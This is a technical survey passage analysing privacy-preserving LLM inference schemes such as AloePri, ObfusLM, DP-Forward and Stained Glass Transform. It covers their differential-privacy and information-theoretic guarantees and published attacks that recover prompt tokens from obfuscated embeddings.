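*Privacy from Symmetry* cites, as related support, a theorem that depends on a similar condition. In *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024) consider a client and a server that jointly train a model. The client holds the data X and a single linear layer W, and sends the server only the product XW. For any rotation U, starting with the data XU and the weights UᵀW would give the same product, because XUUᵀW = XW. Semenov and colleagues prove that the two starting points also give the same product as each other at every later step of gradient descent, since the weight updates rotate in the same way. The server therefore cannot distinguish X from any rotated version of it.

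The conclusion that the server can recover the data only up to a rotation assumes that the server has no prior information about the data's distribution. In the example with "yes" and "no", a server without the vocabulary would know only that the secret lies somewhere on a circle of radius √5, while one with the vocabulary would also know that just one point on the circle is a token. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the remaining ambiguity protects the client only if the server lacks the vocabulary. Semenov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have little effect for language models, whose inputs are discrete.

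Even when the embedding table is private, a server that knows the language has prior information about the embeddings. Some tokens are far more common than others, and tokens with related meanings tend to have related embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such regularities to translate embeddings of whole texts from one model's coordinates into another's without matched pairs. The translated vectors were enough to infer sensitive facts about the documents. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same task using only a linear map, and rotations are linear maps. Neither paper attacks ConjFormer's token embeddings, but both make it risky to assume that a server needs matched pairs to align two sets of coordinates.

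A security proof for ConjFormer would therefore have to assume that the server has the public weights, the uploaded layers and ordinary knowledge of the language, and then show that the fine-tuned embedding table is still hard to infer. Even such a proof would not establish guarantee (2). In a model without position vectors, the prompt "yes yes" produces two identical rotated vectors, while "yes no" produces two different ones, so the server can tell these prompts apart with certainty for any table and key.

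## A secret token substitution built into the model: AloePri

In AloePri, which Lin and colleagues at ByteDance and Nanjing University introduced in March 2026, the client sends text, whereas a ConjFormer client looks up its own embeddings and sends vectors. The AloePri client uses a secret list to replace each token of the prompt with another from the same vocabulary, then sends the resulting gibberish to a server that runs an altered copy of the model. The server replies in the same kind of gibberish, which the client translates back. Ordinary serving software can run the altered model. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, the first token of a reply took 172 milliseconds instead of 166, and benchmark scores fell by at most 3.5%.

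Lin and colleagues call the general method covariant obfuscation, because the client transforms the data and the weights together. It has five parts: a transformation φ_X of the input, a transformation φ_Θ of the weights, a transformation φ_Y of the output, its inverse ψ_Y, and the function f̃ that the server computes. For an original model f with weights θ, they must satisfy

f̃(φ_X(x), φ_Θ(θ)) ≈ φ_Y(f(x, θ)) and ψ_Y(φ_Y(y)) = y.

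Disguising and then computing must give nearly the same result as computing and then disguising. The designer can check this one layer at a time. If one layer has error e₁, and the next has error e₂ and stretches distances by a factor of at most M, their combined error is at most M·e₁ + e₂. Neither condition guarantees secrecy, since a client that changes nothing satisfies both.

On secrecy, the designers aim only for "adjustable security for constrained attackers in real-world scenarios", not worst-case ones.

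### One token from client to server and back

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens: 1 is "fever", 2 is "rash", 3 is "piano" and 4 is "invoice". The client draws a secret permutation τ that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 2 and 4 to 1.

1. The client's prompt is "fever", which is token 1. Since τ(1) = 3, the client sends "piano".
2. The server looks up row 3 of its embedding table. Before uploading the model, the client moved the embedding of "fever" to this row, so the server fetches the right embedding in disguised form.
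3. The layers process it as they would process "fever". The output layer gives every token a score, and the client has shuffled these scores with τ as well. The best continuation is "rash", whose score is now in position 4, so the server returns "invoice".
4. The client applies the inverse of τ to token 4 and reads "rash".

To continue the reply, the server appends "invoice" to the prompt and runs the model again. This works because the input and output use the same permutation.

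### Concealing the permutation

Shuffling the embedding table would not hide τ from a server that has the public table, since it could match the rows. The client therefore adds noise to the weights and multiplies them by secret key matrices. If Π is the permutation matrix of τ, the server receives

W̃_embed = Π(W_embed + N_e)P and W̃_head = Q(W_head + N_h)Πᵀ,

where W_head is the output layer and N_e and N_h are Gaussian noise. By default, the noise in the embedding table has the same standard deviation as the table's own entries. In the output layer, the ratio is one fifth.

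The key matrix P has d rows and d + 2h columns, so it makes every hidden state wider, by 256 numbers at the default h = 128. The matrix Q undoes it. In block form,

P = [B C E]Z and Q = Zᵀ[B⁻¹; F; D], with CF = 0 and ED = 0,

where Z is orthogonal. Multiplying the two gives PQ = BB⁻¹ + CF + ED = I. The client keeps B, E, F and Z the same throughout the model but draws C and D afresh each time. Any P therefore cancels any Q, and each layer can have its own pair. B is a random rotation plus a smaller random matrix, so unlike ConjFormer's U it changes the lengths of vectors.

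The client also rotates and rescales the coordinate pairs that RoPE uses inside each attention head, swaps nearby pairs, and then reorders the heads. In the feed-forward step, it reorders and rescales the coordinates. Swapping the RoPE pairs changes the model's output slightly, and so does correcting the normalisation step to account for the stretched vectors.

### What the server can cancel

Because any P cancels any Q, the server can remove the key matrices too. It multiplies the two tables it received:

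W̃_embed W̃_head = Π(W_embed + N_e)(W_head + N_h)Πᵀ.

This leaves a public matrix with noise and a shuffle. Lin and colleagues list several such products, some with attention or feed-forward weights in place of the output layer. They attack these products with Thomas and colleagues' vocabulary matching, but sort the rows of weight matrices instead of hidden states. They then combine the results from different layers by a vote.

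The noise is the main obstacle to this attack. When Lin and colleagues halved the noise in the embedding table of Qwen2.5-14B, the attack recovered more than 30% of tokens. With the recommended settings, recovery varied widely between models:

| Model | Tokens recovered | Personal details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.57% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 4.80% | 1.12% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 5.91% | 2.43% |
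| R1-Distill-32B | 10.10% | 2.63% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 12.36% | 2.37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.51% | not given |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.64% | 1.23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.05% | 1.62% |

The paper's headline figure of less than 5% is for DeepSeek. It is unclear why recovery varies between models. Llama 3 8B had the lowest recovery although its embedding noise was only half the usual strength. Personal details were recovered less often than single tokens, presumably because a name or phone number usually consists of several tokens and the attacker must guess all of them correctly.

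These percentages are averages over text, but the attack recovers entries of τ. In every prompt under the same key, the server can read the tokens whose substitutes it has found, and the rest stay hidden.

Changing the lengths of vectors does not remove every invariant either. Take the public embeddings, multiply them by the query weights for one RoPE pair, and call the resulting table Q₂, with one row q of two numbers per token. The client's rotation and scaling multiply every row by the same invertible 2 × 2 matrix R. The quantity q(Q₂ᵀQ₂)⁻¹qᵀ stays the same, because

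qR(RᵀQ₂ᵀQ₂R)⁻¹Rᵀqᵀ = q(Q₂ᵀQ₂)⁻¹qᵀ.

It measures a token's length relative to the spread of the whole table, and stretching the table stretches both. Noise and shuffled heads disturb the comparison, and attacks based on invariants recovered 5.95% of tokens from Qwen2.5-14B. A trained inverter recovered no tokens from the same model, although it recovered most tokens from two of the noise-based schemes in the next section.

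Lin and colleagues also tested an attack on the model's internal states. The attacker records the attention scores or hidden states of a private prompt, then adjusts a trial input until it produces similar ones. They added the protections in stages:

| Protection | Tokens recovered from attention scores | Tokens recovered from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 87.14% | 40.0% |
| Noise and key matrices | 87.14% | 0.82% |
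| Noise, key matrices, shuffled heads and pairs | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The key matrices made no difference to the attention scores because they cancel before the server computes the scores. The fall from 87% to zero is due entirely to shuffling heads and RoPE pairs, and it shows only that an attack designed for heads in their usual order fails when the order changes. Swapping the pairs has to leave the scores nearly correct for the model to work, and reordering the heads leaves each head's scores intact, so an attacker could try to match the heads to those of the public model before starting.

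### A differential privacy theorem

Lin and colleagues give different security proofs in two versions of the paper. One version uses Rényi-metric differential privacy, a relative of the metric differential privacy in the first section. It compares the attacker's views of two prompts by their Rényi divergence. For order 2, the order in the proof, this is

D₂(p‖q) = ln Σ p(v)²/q(v),

the logarithm of the average ratio p(v)/q(v) when v comes from p. (For continuous views, an integral replaces the sum.) The definition requires, for every pair of prompts x and x′,

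D₂(view of x ‖ view of x′) ≤ ε·d(x, x′).

This version of metric differential privacy limits an average of the ratio over possible views, whereas the ordinary version limits the ratio for every view. The bound still covers every pair of prompts, as a worst-case guarantee should.

The distance d(x, x′) is the smallest number of swaps of vocabulary items that turns x into x′. Swapping "fever" and "cough" turns "fever rash" into "cough rash", so their distance is 1. Turning "fever rash" into "rash cough" takes two swaps.

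Theorem 4 combines two sources of protection. Before applying τ, the client randomly perturbs its prompt, choosing a replacement y with probability proportional to e^(−ε₁·d(x, y)). The noise in the weights, meanwhile, makes similar keys hard to tell apart: if two permutations are i swaps apart, the divergence between the uploaded weights is at most ε₂i². For a vocabulary of n tokens, the theorem then gives

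ε = ε₁ − ε₁²/(4(n − 1)ε₂) if ε₁ ≤ 2(n − 1)ε₂, and ε = (n − 1)ε₂ otherwise.

If two prompts are r swaps apart, the proof accounts for i of the swaps with a different key and the remaining r − i with the perturbation. It then minimizes the total, ε₁(r − i) + ε₂i², over i.

Perturbing the prompt without a secret permutation would already give ε₁, so the fraction in the formula is the improvement over data-only noise. For example, if ε₁ = ε₂ = 1 and n = 150,000, the improvement is 1/(4 · 149,999), or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, and ε falls from 1 to 0.9999983.

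### What the theorem protects

The checks in this part are independent analysis based on the paper's definitions and default settings. Lin and colleagues did not perform these checks, and nobody else appears to have published them.

The most serious gap concerns repeated tokens. A permutation of the vocabulary sends equal tokens to equal tokens, so it cannot turn "fever fever" into "fever rash". The minimum in the definition of distance is then over an empty set, so the distance is infinite and the theorem places no limit on how well the server can tell the two prompts apart. The server can tell them apart with certainty, just as a ConjFormer server can tell "yes yes" from "yes no". The random perturbation would not help, because it gives probability zero to any prompt at infinite distance and so never changes the pattern of repetition. AloePri therefore fails guarantee (2) even for a single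 prompt. Longer texts expose much more, since two passages of a few hundred tokens almost never repeat their words in the same places.

For prompts with the same pattern, the improvement of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ is doubtful. The formula's minimum is at i = ε₁/(2ε₂), which is half a swap in the example. The number of swaps must be whole, and both i = 0 and i = 1 give a total of exactly r, the same as perturbation alone. The proof yields an improvement only if ε₂ is smaller than ε₁.

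With the default noise, ε₂ is enormous. Lin and colleagues compute it as π²(ε_e + ε_h), where

ε_e = (λ₁² + λ₂²)/(2σ²),

λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest singular values of the embedding table, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and ε_h is the same expression for the output layer. A table with n rows whose entries are about as large as the noise has squared singular values that average at least nσ². This makes ε_e at least n. In the output layer the noise is five times weaker relative to the weights, so ε_h is at least 25n. For n = 150,000, ε₂ is at least 26π²n, or about 38 million.

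A client could not use a small ε₁ either. Each word of a prompt has about 150,000 possible replacements at distance 1. At ε₁ = 1, these have a combined weight of 150,000/e ≈ 55,000, compared with 1 for keeping the word, so the perturbation would replace nearly every word in the prompt. Keeping half the words requires ε₁ ≈ ln 150,000 ≈ 12. Then the average probability ratio for a single changed word can be as high as 150,000, which is enough to identify one word in the vocabulary.

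The tested system does not perturb prompts. Lin and colleagues describe its token substitution as deterministic, and none of the six privacy settings they list for their experiments corresponds to ε₁. Without the perturbation, the second case of the theorem applies and ε = (n − 1)ε₂, which is more than 5 × 10¹². A bound this large rules out no attack, so the evidence for the system's secrecy has to come from the experiments. The bound does not imply that an attack exists, and its proof is conservative, since it assumes that the server sees the noisy weights without the key matrices.

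The other version of the paper bounds mutual information between τ and the uploaded weights. From this it derives a limit on the rate p at which an attacker who sees only the weights can recover entries of τ:

KL(p‖1/n) ≤ ((n − 1)/2n)·ln det M.

KL measures how far p exceeds the guessing rate of 1/n, and M compares the spread of the weights with the noise in every direction. Even if the attacker always succeeds, the left side is only ln n, or about 11.9, so the bound limits the attacker's success only when the right side is smaller than that. If the weights had the same spread in every direction and no correlations, the right side would be about 10,100 for a model of width 5,120 with the default noise. Correlations in real tables lower this figure, but they would have to lower it more than 800-fold for the bound to be useful. The bound also covers only the weights, and the paper relies on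 experiments for an attacker who sees prompts as well.

### A cipher with 150,000 symbols

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that replacing tokens according to a fixed permutation is a substitution cipher, which preserves token frequencies. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the cipher has 150,000! possible keys, or about 2^(2.4 million), but as *Rashid* (2026) notes, frequency analysis can break such ciphers given enough text.

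The frequency tests used Chinese medical questions and answers as the private text. The attacker ranked the tokens of the disguised text by frequency and compared the ranking with that of its own text. Its 100 best guesses included the right token for 1.0% of tokens when it had only general web text, 3.8% when it had other medical dialogues, and 16.5% when it had a different part of the same collection. Even with text from the same collection, a network trained to solve substitution ciphers scored only 2.1 out of 100 on BLEU-4, a measure of shared word sequences.

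In *AlienLM*, Kim and Kang (2026) found frequency matching even less effective against a similar scheme. Their client also swaps tokens by a secret list, but it adapts the model by fine-tuning it on swapped text through a commercial interface. Frequency matching recovered less than 0.01% of the list. They explain that five letters make up over 40% of English text, whereas in a large vocabulary all but a few very common tokens have frequencies too similar to tell apart.

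The few common tokens matter to a codebreaker because they make up much of the text and reveal the grammar of each sentence. Under Zipf's law, which roughly describes most languages, the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so the top 100 of 150,000 tokens make up about 42% of running text. Weiss, Konstantinov and Sheetrit (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, used a language model to reconstruct text with the right meaning from unreliable token guesses. They got these guesses by clustering noisy traces of a processor's cache, observed while a model on the same machine was writing. They did not study ciphers, but a server could refine its guesses about τ in a similar way.

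A server can also generate its own text for comparison instead of finding text that resembles the client's. It holds a working copy of the disguised model, so it can generate as much text as it likes with both that model and the public one. Apart from the effects of the added noise, the two collections would have the same statistics up to τ, including which tokens tend to follow which. Lin and colleagues did not test this attack.

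In principle, a single long prompt may be enough to determine the secret substitution for the tokens it contains. A token drawn at random from 150,000 carries 17.2 bits, while a token of ordinary text carries perhaps 4 bits under a good language model. Each token of the prompt therefore gives the attacker about 13 bits of evidence, and each distinct token adds 17.2 bits of unknown key. If fewer than about three quarters of the tokens are distinct, as is usual in a text of several hundred words, probably only one decipherment makes sense. Finding it may be very hard, so the client's protection would be computational, and no proof supports it.

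### One known passage

As with ConjFormer, a server that knows the plaintext of one passage can recognise its tokens in every other prompt under the same key, and a known document containing the whole vocabulary would reveal all of τ. The server can also recognise those tokens in the model's replies, because they use the same permutation.

Kim and Kang gave an attacker 1,000 matching pairs of plain and disguised texts, which covered about 20,000 different tokens. The attacker could not work out the substitution for any other token. By Zipf's law, though, the 20,000 most common tokens make up about 84% of running text.

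An AloePri server has more information because it also holds the weights. In the product W̃_embed W̃_head, rows and columns have the same secret order. If the server knows the substitutes of k tokens, it can label k columns and compare the k labelled scores in each unknown row with the public ones. With the default noise, the public score accounts for roughly half the variance of the disguised one. If the scores were independent and Gaussian, each would supply about 0.47 of the 17.2 bits needed to identify a token, so about 37 known tokens would carry enough information. Real scores are correlated, so the server would need more known tokens, but a page of text contains hundreds of different tokens, and the server can label another column each time it identifies one. This calculation is untested, but it gives reason to doubt that the tokens outside a known passage stay hidden.

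Replacing τ limits the damage if the client also replaces the noise and key matrices. With the old ones, a new permutation would only reorder the same rows, and the server could match them exactly. Disguising the whole model again takes about three and a half minutes for a 14-billion-parameter model and eight hours for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and the client must then upload the result, so using fresh keys for every prompt is impractical.

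By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an independent attack on AloePri or a reply to its theorem. *DeepInvert* (2026), an inversion attack on obfuscated language models, observes that designers usually combine vocabulary permutation with other disguises, as AloePri does. The closest parallel is the attack in *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) on systems in which a server computes on encrypted data and hides its weights by adding noise to its answers and shuffling them. Like AloePri's designers, the designers of these systems had appealed to differential privacy. Kim and Lee found that the protection fails when the noise is low enough for the system to compute correctly. For a linear layer with d inputs, an attacker can use d + 1 permitted queries to exactly recover a summary of the layer that does not depend on the shuffled order.

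## Noisy and mixed embeddings: ObfusLM, DP-Forward and Stained Glass Transform

In ObfusLM, DP-Forward and Stained Glass Transform, the client hides the prompt by replacing its embeddings with mixtures or noisy copies, and the server runs the model on these. Unlike a secret rotation, noise does not cancel before the output, so noise that hinders an attacker also hinders the model. Kim and Lee found that noise weak enough for correct computation gives too little protection, which is a reason for caution about any scheme of this kind.

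InstaHide, a 2020 scheme for training image classifiers on disguised pictures, is an early example of mixing that failed. It added each private image to several others with random weights, then randomly flipped the signs of the pixels. Its designers argued that an attacker would have to search an enormous number of combinations. Carlini and colleagues broke it soon afterwards. They took the absolute value of each pixel, which removed the effect of the sign flips, and used a trained network to recognise which disguised pictures shared an original. Because each original appeared in many mixtures, they could then solve for it.

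### Blending similar tokens

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObfusLM*, described a forerunner of AloePri with the same kind of secret vocabulary permutation. Instead of protecting the embedding and output tables with noise and key matrices, the client blends each row with the rows of similar tokens:

1. The client measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and groups similar tokens into clusters of size k.
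2. Within each cluster, it computes weights proportional to the similarities and adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights.
3. It replaces each token's row with the weighted sum of the rows in its cluster.

Suppose a cluster consists of "fever" at (1, 0) and "cough" at (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. A token's similarity to itself is 1, so before noise is added, the new row for "fever" gives "fever" a weight of 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 and "cough" a weight of 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44, which puts it at (0.91, 0.27). The new row for "cough" is (0.89, 0.33). The distance between the two words falls from 0.63 to 0.07, but both rows still point in roughly the right direction for a symptom, so the model can use them.

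The security claim is called (k, ε)-anonymity. Let P(e) be the disguised version of an embedding e. For every e, there must be at least k embeddings e′ such that, for every set O of outputs,

Pr[P(e) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[P(e′) ∈ O].

The paper recommends ε = 0.1. At that setting, an attacker who sees one blended row and must choose among four equally likely tokens has at most a 27% chance of picking the right one.

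Differential privacy would make "fever" hard to distinguish from every other token, including "invoice". ObfusLM makes a token hard to distinguish only from others in its cluster, because hiding the difference between dissimilar words reduces accuracy more. The server may therefore learn that a patient has a symptom without learning which one. Tokens with no sufficiently similar neighbour get no protection, and Lin and colleagues say they do not intend to protect such tokens. These exceptions would barely change an average over the vocabulary, but a prompt's most sensitive word could be one of them.

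The definition also covers only one row at a time, but the server holds the whole table and sees whole prompts. The client draws the noise once, when it builds the table, so a repeated token has the same number every time. As with AloePri, the server can distinguish "fever fever" from "fever rash" with certainty. It can also use the rest of a sentence to choose between "fever" and "cough", which the 27% bound does not account for.

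### Noise calibrated to a whole prompt

DP-Forward leaves the vocabulary unchanged and adds noise to the embeddings. The client computes a matrix with one row per token, using either the embedding table or the first few layers of the model. It scales the matrix to a fixed overall size, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result. *DP-Forward* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) claims local differential privacy for both fine-tuning data and later prompts. The paper reports that accuracy on three typical tasks stays close to that of an unprotected model, and that the success rate of embedding inversion falls by up to 88 percentage points.

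This guarantee covers any two prompts and protects the whole matrix rather than a single token. The client draws fresh noise each time, so the privacy budgets of repeated prompts add up under standard composition. ObfusLM has no comparable bound for either one prompt or many.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. For example, suppose ε = 15 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and let C be the square root of the sum of the scaled matrix's squared entries. The scaled matrices of two prompts are then at most 2C apart, and the required noise has a standard deviation of about 0.72C in every entry. For a prompt of 50 tokens with 768 numbers each, the noise has about 20,000 times as much energy as the signal.

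Someone who knows that the prompt is one of two candidates at the maximum distance can still identify the right one 92% of the time, by combining weak evidence from all 38,400 entries. If the candidates differ in only one token, and the embeddings have equal lengths and are at right angles, the success rate is 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Enough signal can survive to answer one yes-or-no question about a sentence, such as whether a film review is favourable, even when there is far too little to identify each word.

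Differential privacy also limits the accuracy of the yes-or-no answer. If both answers are equally common and δ is negligible, a classifier that sees only the noisy version can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% at ε = 1, 95% at ε = 3 and practically 100% at ε = 15, where the probability of an output can differ between prompts by a factor of 3.3 million. The formal bound at ε = 15 would allow an attacker to identify almost any token, so any remaining protection comes from the shape of the Gaussian noise.

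### Noise chosen by a neural network

Roberts, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Obfuscations Of LLM Embedding Sequences*, train a network to choose the noise. They work at Protopia AI, the company that developed Stained Glass Transform, and they point out that an attacker can often see through ordinary Gaussian noise by looking for the nearest entry in the embedding table. Their transform reads the whole prompt x on the client's side and computes a shift μ(x) and a variance for every number in every embedding. The client sends

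x̃ = x + μ(x) + Σ(x)^½ u,

where Σ(x) is the diagonal matrix of variances and u is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The server runs its ordinary model on x̃ and can read the reply, which the scheme does not disguise.

Training adjusts the transform to balance a utility term against an obfuscation term, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The utility term compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the transform. The obfuscation term favors embeddings that are hard to reconstruct, in part by lowering the mutual information I(X; X̃) between the original and the disguised prompt.

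Each prompt produces a Gaussian distribution of outputs, so x̃ follows a mixture of Gaussians over the whole dataset. The entropy of such a mixture has no exact formula, so Roberts and colleagues look for an approximation that gives the network a useful signal for reducing leakage. This is reasonable for training, but a guarantee needs an upper bound on the leakage. The size of the dataset also limits the mutual information. A million equally likely prompts have an entropy of about 20 bits, so the mutual information cannot exceed that even if the transform hides nothing.

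Mutual information is an average, so any guarantee based on it is of type (1). The scheme has no ε that holds for every pair of prompts.

### A limit relative to what the attacker already knows

To connect mutual information with reconstruction, Roberts and colleagues cite a theory called PAC privacy (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Let p₀ be the probability that an attacker who knows only the distribution of the data can reconstruct the input, by some stated standard of success. Let p be the probability once the attacker has seen the view V. Then

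p log₂(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(X; V).

The left side is KL(p‖p₀), the same measure as in the bound on AloePri's permutation.

For example, if an attacker can guess a token 5% of the time without seeing anything and the view leaks one bit, the inequality allows a success rate of up to 45%. If the attacker has already narrowed the token down to two equally likely diagnoses, p₀ is 50% and one bit allows certainty. For a whole prompt with p₀ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a 10-bit leak still allows full reconstruction up to about 10.5% of the time, which is close to the rate for a scheme that fully exposes one prompt in ten and hides the rest.

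Both the limit and the mutual information therefore depend on the assumed prior. An estimate made for ordinary text does not apply to an attacker who knows that a message concerns one of two patients. The designer would have to recompute both sides of the inequality for that attacker. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its definition compares pairs of inputs without assigning them probabilities.

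Roberts and colleagues note that the inequality is not tight and that schemes usually protect better in practice than it implies. They also test their trained transforms with token-level privacy measures and standard model-quality benchmarks. The privacy measures show how well the transforms resist particular attacks on typical text, so the results depend on the quality of those attacks.

### An attack that learns from intercepted prompts

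*DeepInvert*, published by researchers at Ant Group in August 2026, shows how much a better attack can change the results. It trains a network to turn disguised embeddings back into tokens. In the main experiments, the client runs the first three layers of the model and sends the disguised hidden states to the server. The attacker knows the architecture and the obfuscation method but not the client's secret random choices.

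The attacker makes training examples with known answers by disguising its own text, called shadow data, with its own copy of the defence. An earlier attack, InvBert, trains on such examples but does poorly against ObfusLM because it learns the peculiarities of the attacker's copy, whose permutation and clusters differ from the client's. DeepInvert uses seven copies with different random choices, so its network has to rely on patterns they share.

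It then trains on the client's own disguised prompts, without knowing what they say. A server has plenty of these. Training on them uses two versions of the inverter, a teacher and a student:

1. The attacker makes two damaged copies of a disguised prompt, replacing about 20% of the positions in one and 40% in the other with a blank marker.
2. The teacher sees the lightly damaged copy and assigns a probability to every token at each position. The attacker keeps the 500 most likely candidates, because the right token is often among the leading candidates long before it ranks first.
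3. The student sees the heavily damaged copy and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's. They are a running average of the student's past weights, which prevents the two from chasing each other's latest mistakes.

To match the teacher, the student must infer missing tokens from their neighbours, so it learns the structure of the client's disguised text. ObfusLM has to preserve this structure because the model also relies on it. The attacker alternates between self-training and training on the shadow data, raising the share of self-training from 30% in the first pass over the data to 70% in the last.

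Against schemes that add noise, the attacker also rescales the vectors and discards directions in which clean embeddings hardly vary. Embeddings are concentrated in relatively few directions, whereas the noise spreads over all 768, so keeping 384 of them removes half of the noise energy and little of the signal. This doesn't violate differential privacy, whose guarantee holds after any further processing.

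### Results across nine defences

The Ant Group researchers tested nine defences. The table shows results for six of them on classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The researchers used RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters that is 95.4% accurate on this task without protection. The last two columns give the share of tokens for which the top guess was right.

| Defence | Method | Task accuracy | Best earlier attack | DeepInvert |
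|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLMs | Shuffled vocabulary, distance-preserving transformation | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Datamix | Mixed inputs | 90.0% | 81.9% | 93.8% |
| Santext, ε = 3 | Random token replacement | 84.6% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| Custext, ε = 3 | Random token replacement | 93.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| TextObfuscator, ε = 3 | Clustering and noise | 90.7% | 79.3% | 91.6% |
| ObfusLM, ε = 3 | Shuffled vocabulary, clustering | 89.8% | 72.4% | 82.7% |
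| ObfusLM, ε = 0.1 | Shuffled vocabulary, clustering | 86.4% | 26.2% | 73.5% |

The largest improvement is on ObfusLM at its recommended setting, where recovery rose from 26.2% to 73.5%. The earlier figure fits the claim by Lin and colleagues that ObfusLM resists inversion nearly 80% of the time. The earlier attacks recovered less because they did not use structure already present in the scheme.

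The 73.5% figure is for an attacker whose training prompts include the ones under attack. This is realistic for a server that stores its traffic and attacks it later, but not for one that must read each new prompt on arrival. When the attacker trained on 1,821 other disguised prompts instead, recovery was 54.5%. It was 40.2% with 50 other prompts and 34.4% with none. In a separate test where the attacker's own text came from Wikipedia instead of film reviews, recovery was 47.1%, compared with 18.4% for InvBert.

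The three remaining defences, DPNR, CAPE and DP-Forward, scale the hidden states and then add noise to them. The scaling limits how far apart the states of two inputs can be, which determines how much noise a given ε requires. DPNR limits each coordinate separately, while CAPE and DP-Forward limit the whole vector or matrix. TextObfuscator has no such limit, so its nominal ε provides no guarantee. Against DPNR at ε = 10, DeepInvert recovered 77.3% of tokens.

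### Where differential privacy held

CAPE and DP-Forward were more robust. On the film reviews at low ε, they kept the classifier useful while limiting how many tokens DeepInvert could recover. This agrees with the calculation above, in which noise can leave enough signal to classify a sentence but not to recover its words.

The attack's failure is weak evidence of security by itself. When noise makes the early guesses unreliable, self-training on them becomes unstable, so another method might do better. A differential privacy guarantee is stronger evidence because it limits every method, provided that ε is small enough for the limit to be meaningful.

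The advantage disappeared on tasks that depend on individual words. When the model had to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, it scored zero with CAPE or DP-Forward. The researchers also tested defences on models that write answers to medical questions, using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Without protection, ROUGE-1 was 0.80 for Llama 3 8B and 0.96 for Qwen3.5-27B.

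| Defence | Answer quality, Llama | Tokens recovered, Llama | Answer quality, Qwen | Tokens recovered, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObfusLM, ε = 1 | 0.47 | 80.4% | 0.35 | 85.2% |
| Santext, ε = 3 | 0.54 | 71.1% | 0.51 | 72.5% |
| DPNR, ε = 15 | 0.73 | 95.3% | 0.04 | 33.1% |
| DP-Forward, ε = 15 | 0.02 | 8.4% | 0.00 | 8.3% |

DP-Forward was the only defence to keep recovery below 10%, but it made the model's answers useless. Recovery was 8%, some of which may come from guessing very common tokens. Du and colleagues did not design the scheme for generating text, and it would not hide the generated reply.

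DPNR shows that a privacy parameter means little without a proper limit on the distance between inputs. The same ε produced the same amount of noise on both models, but Llama's hidden states were over four times as large as Qwen's, so the signal was about 6.5 times the noise on Llama and 1.5 times on Qwen. Llama could still answer questions, but the attacker could read nearly everything. On Qwen, the model's answers and the attack were both far worse.

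Sensitive words were not safer than others. Against ObfusLM on the medical questions, the attack recovered 76.9% of the tokens marked as sensitive for Llama and 83.9% for Qwen. The attack took one to two days on four data-centre GPUs.

### Removing a learned shift

DeepInvert's nine defences did not include Stained Glass Transform, but in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, two researchers trained a similar learned transform for Qwen3.8-27B. Their network shifts each embedding by an amount that depends on the whole prompt. It can also add learned noise, but they switched the noise off for their tests. On 1,490 multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%, and 30.1% of tokens in an average prompt were no longer closest to their own entry in the embedding table, a share the researchers call the hiding rate.

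They then attacked the transform with chosen inputs. The network computes its shift through a narrow layer of 1,024 numbers, so the shift can point in at most 1,024 of the 5,120 dimensions of an embedding and leaves the others untouched. An attacker with a copy of the transform can exploit this:

1. Run it on known text and subtract the original embeddings to obtain the shifts.
2. Find the main directions in which the shifts vary.
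3. Ignore those directions in an intercepted prompt and look up the nearest table entry using the rest.

By ignoring 64 directions, the attacker recovered all 2,794 content tokens in 96 test prompts. The hiding rate for the same prompts was 59.7%. Directions learned from one trained transform worked against another in all 42 pairs the researchers tried, so the attacker did not need the client's own copy, and keeping the network's weights secret would not have helped.

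This does not break Stained Glass Transform, which still adds noise and may not confine its shift to so few directions. But it shows that a learned shift can appear to protect the prompt in a nearest-neighbour test and still hide nothing from someone who can query the transform. Once an attacker undoes the shift, only noise or a secret key could protect the prompt. OSNIP, a related scheme, adds a key. In the OSNIP paper's tests, an attack succeeded every time against a version without a key and every time the attacker had the right key, but never with the wrong key.

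Weakening the transform did not give a better trade-off either. At 80% strength, the hiding rate fell to 1.1%, but 48 previously correct answers were still wrong, compared with 68 at full strength. At half strength, nothing was hidden and 33 answers were wrong. Small shifts in an embedding change the model's output well before they bring the embedding closer to another token's entry than to its own. *The Emperor's New Embeddings* (Fitzsimons, 2026) similarly criticises how developers of such tools measure privacy and argues that there are fundamental limits to how much the tools can protect.

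### Bounds on estimation error

Another way to avoid relying on particular attacks is to prove that no estimate of the input can be precise. *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds* (Chaudhuri, Guo et al., 2024) takes this approach, applying an inequality from the early 1950s to neural networks that add noise to their last hidden states before classifying an image.

Suppose that changing the input by a vector h changes the hidden state by a vector z. If h is large and z is small compared with the noise, two very different inputs produce nearly the same view, and nobody can estimate the input accurately from it. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the inequality limits the variance of any unbiased estimate of the k-th number in the input:

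variance ≥ h_k² / (exp(‖z‖²/σ²) − 1).

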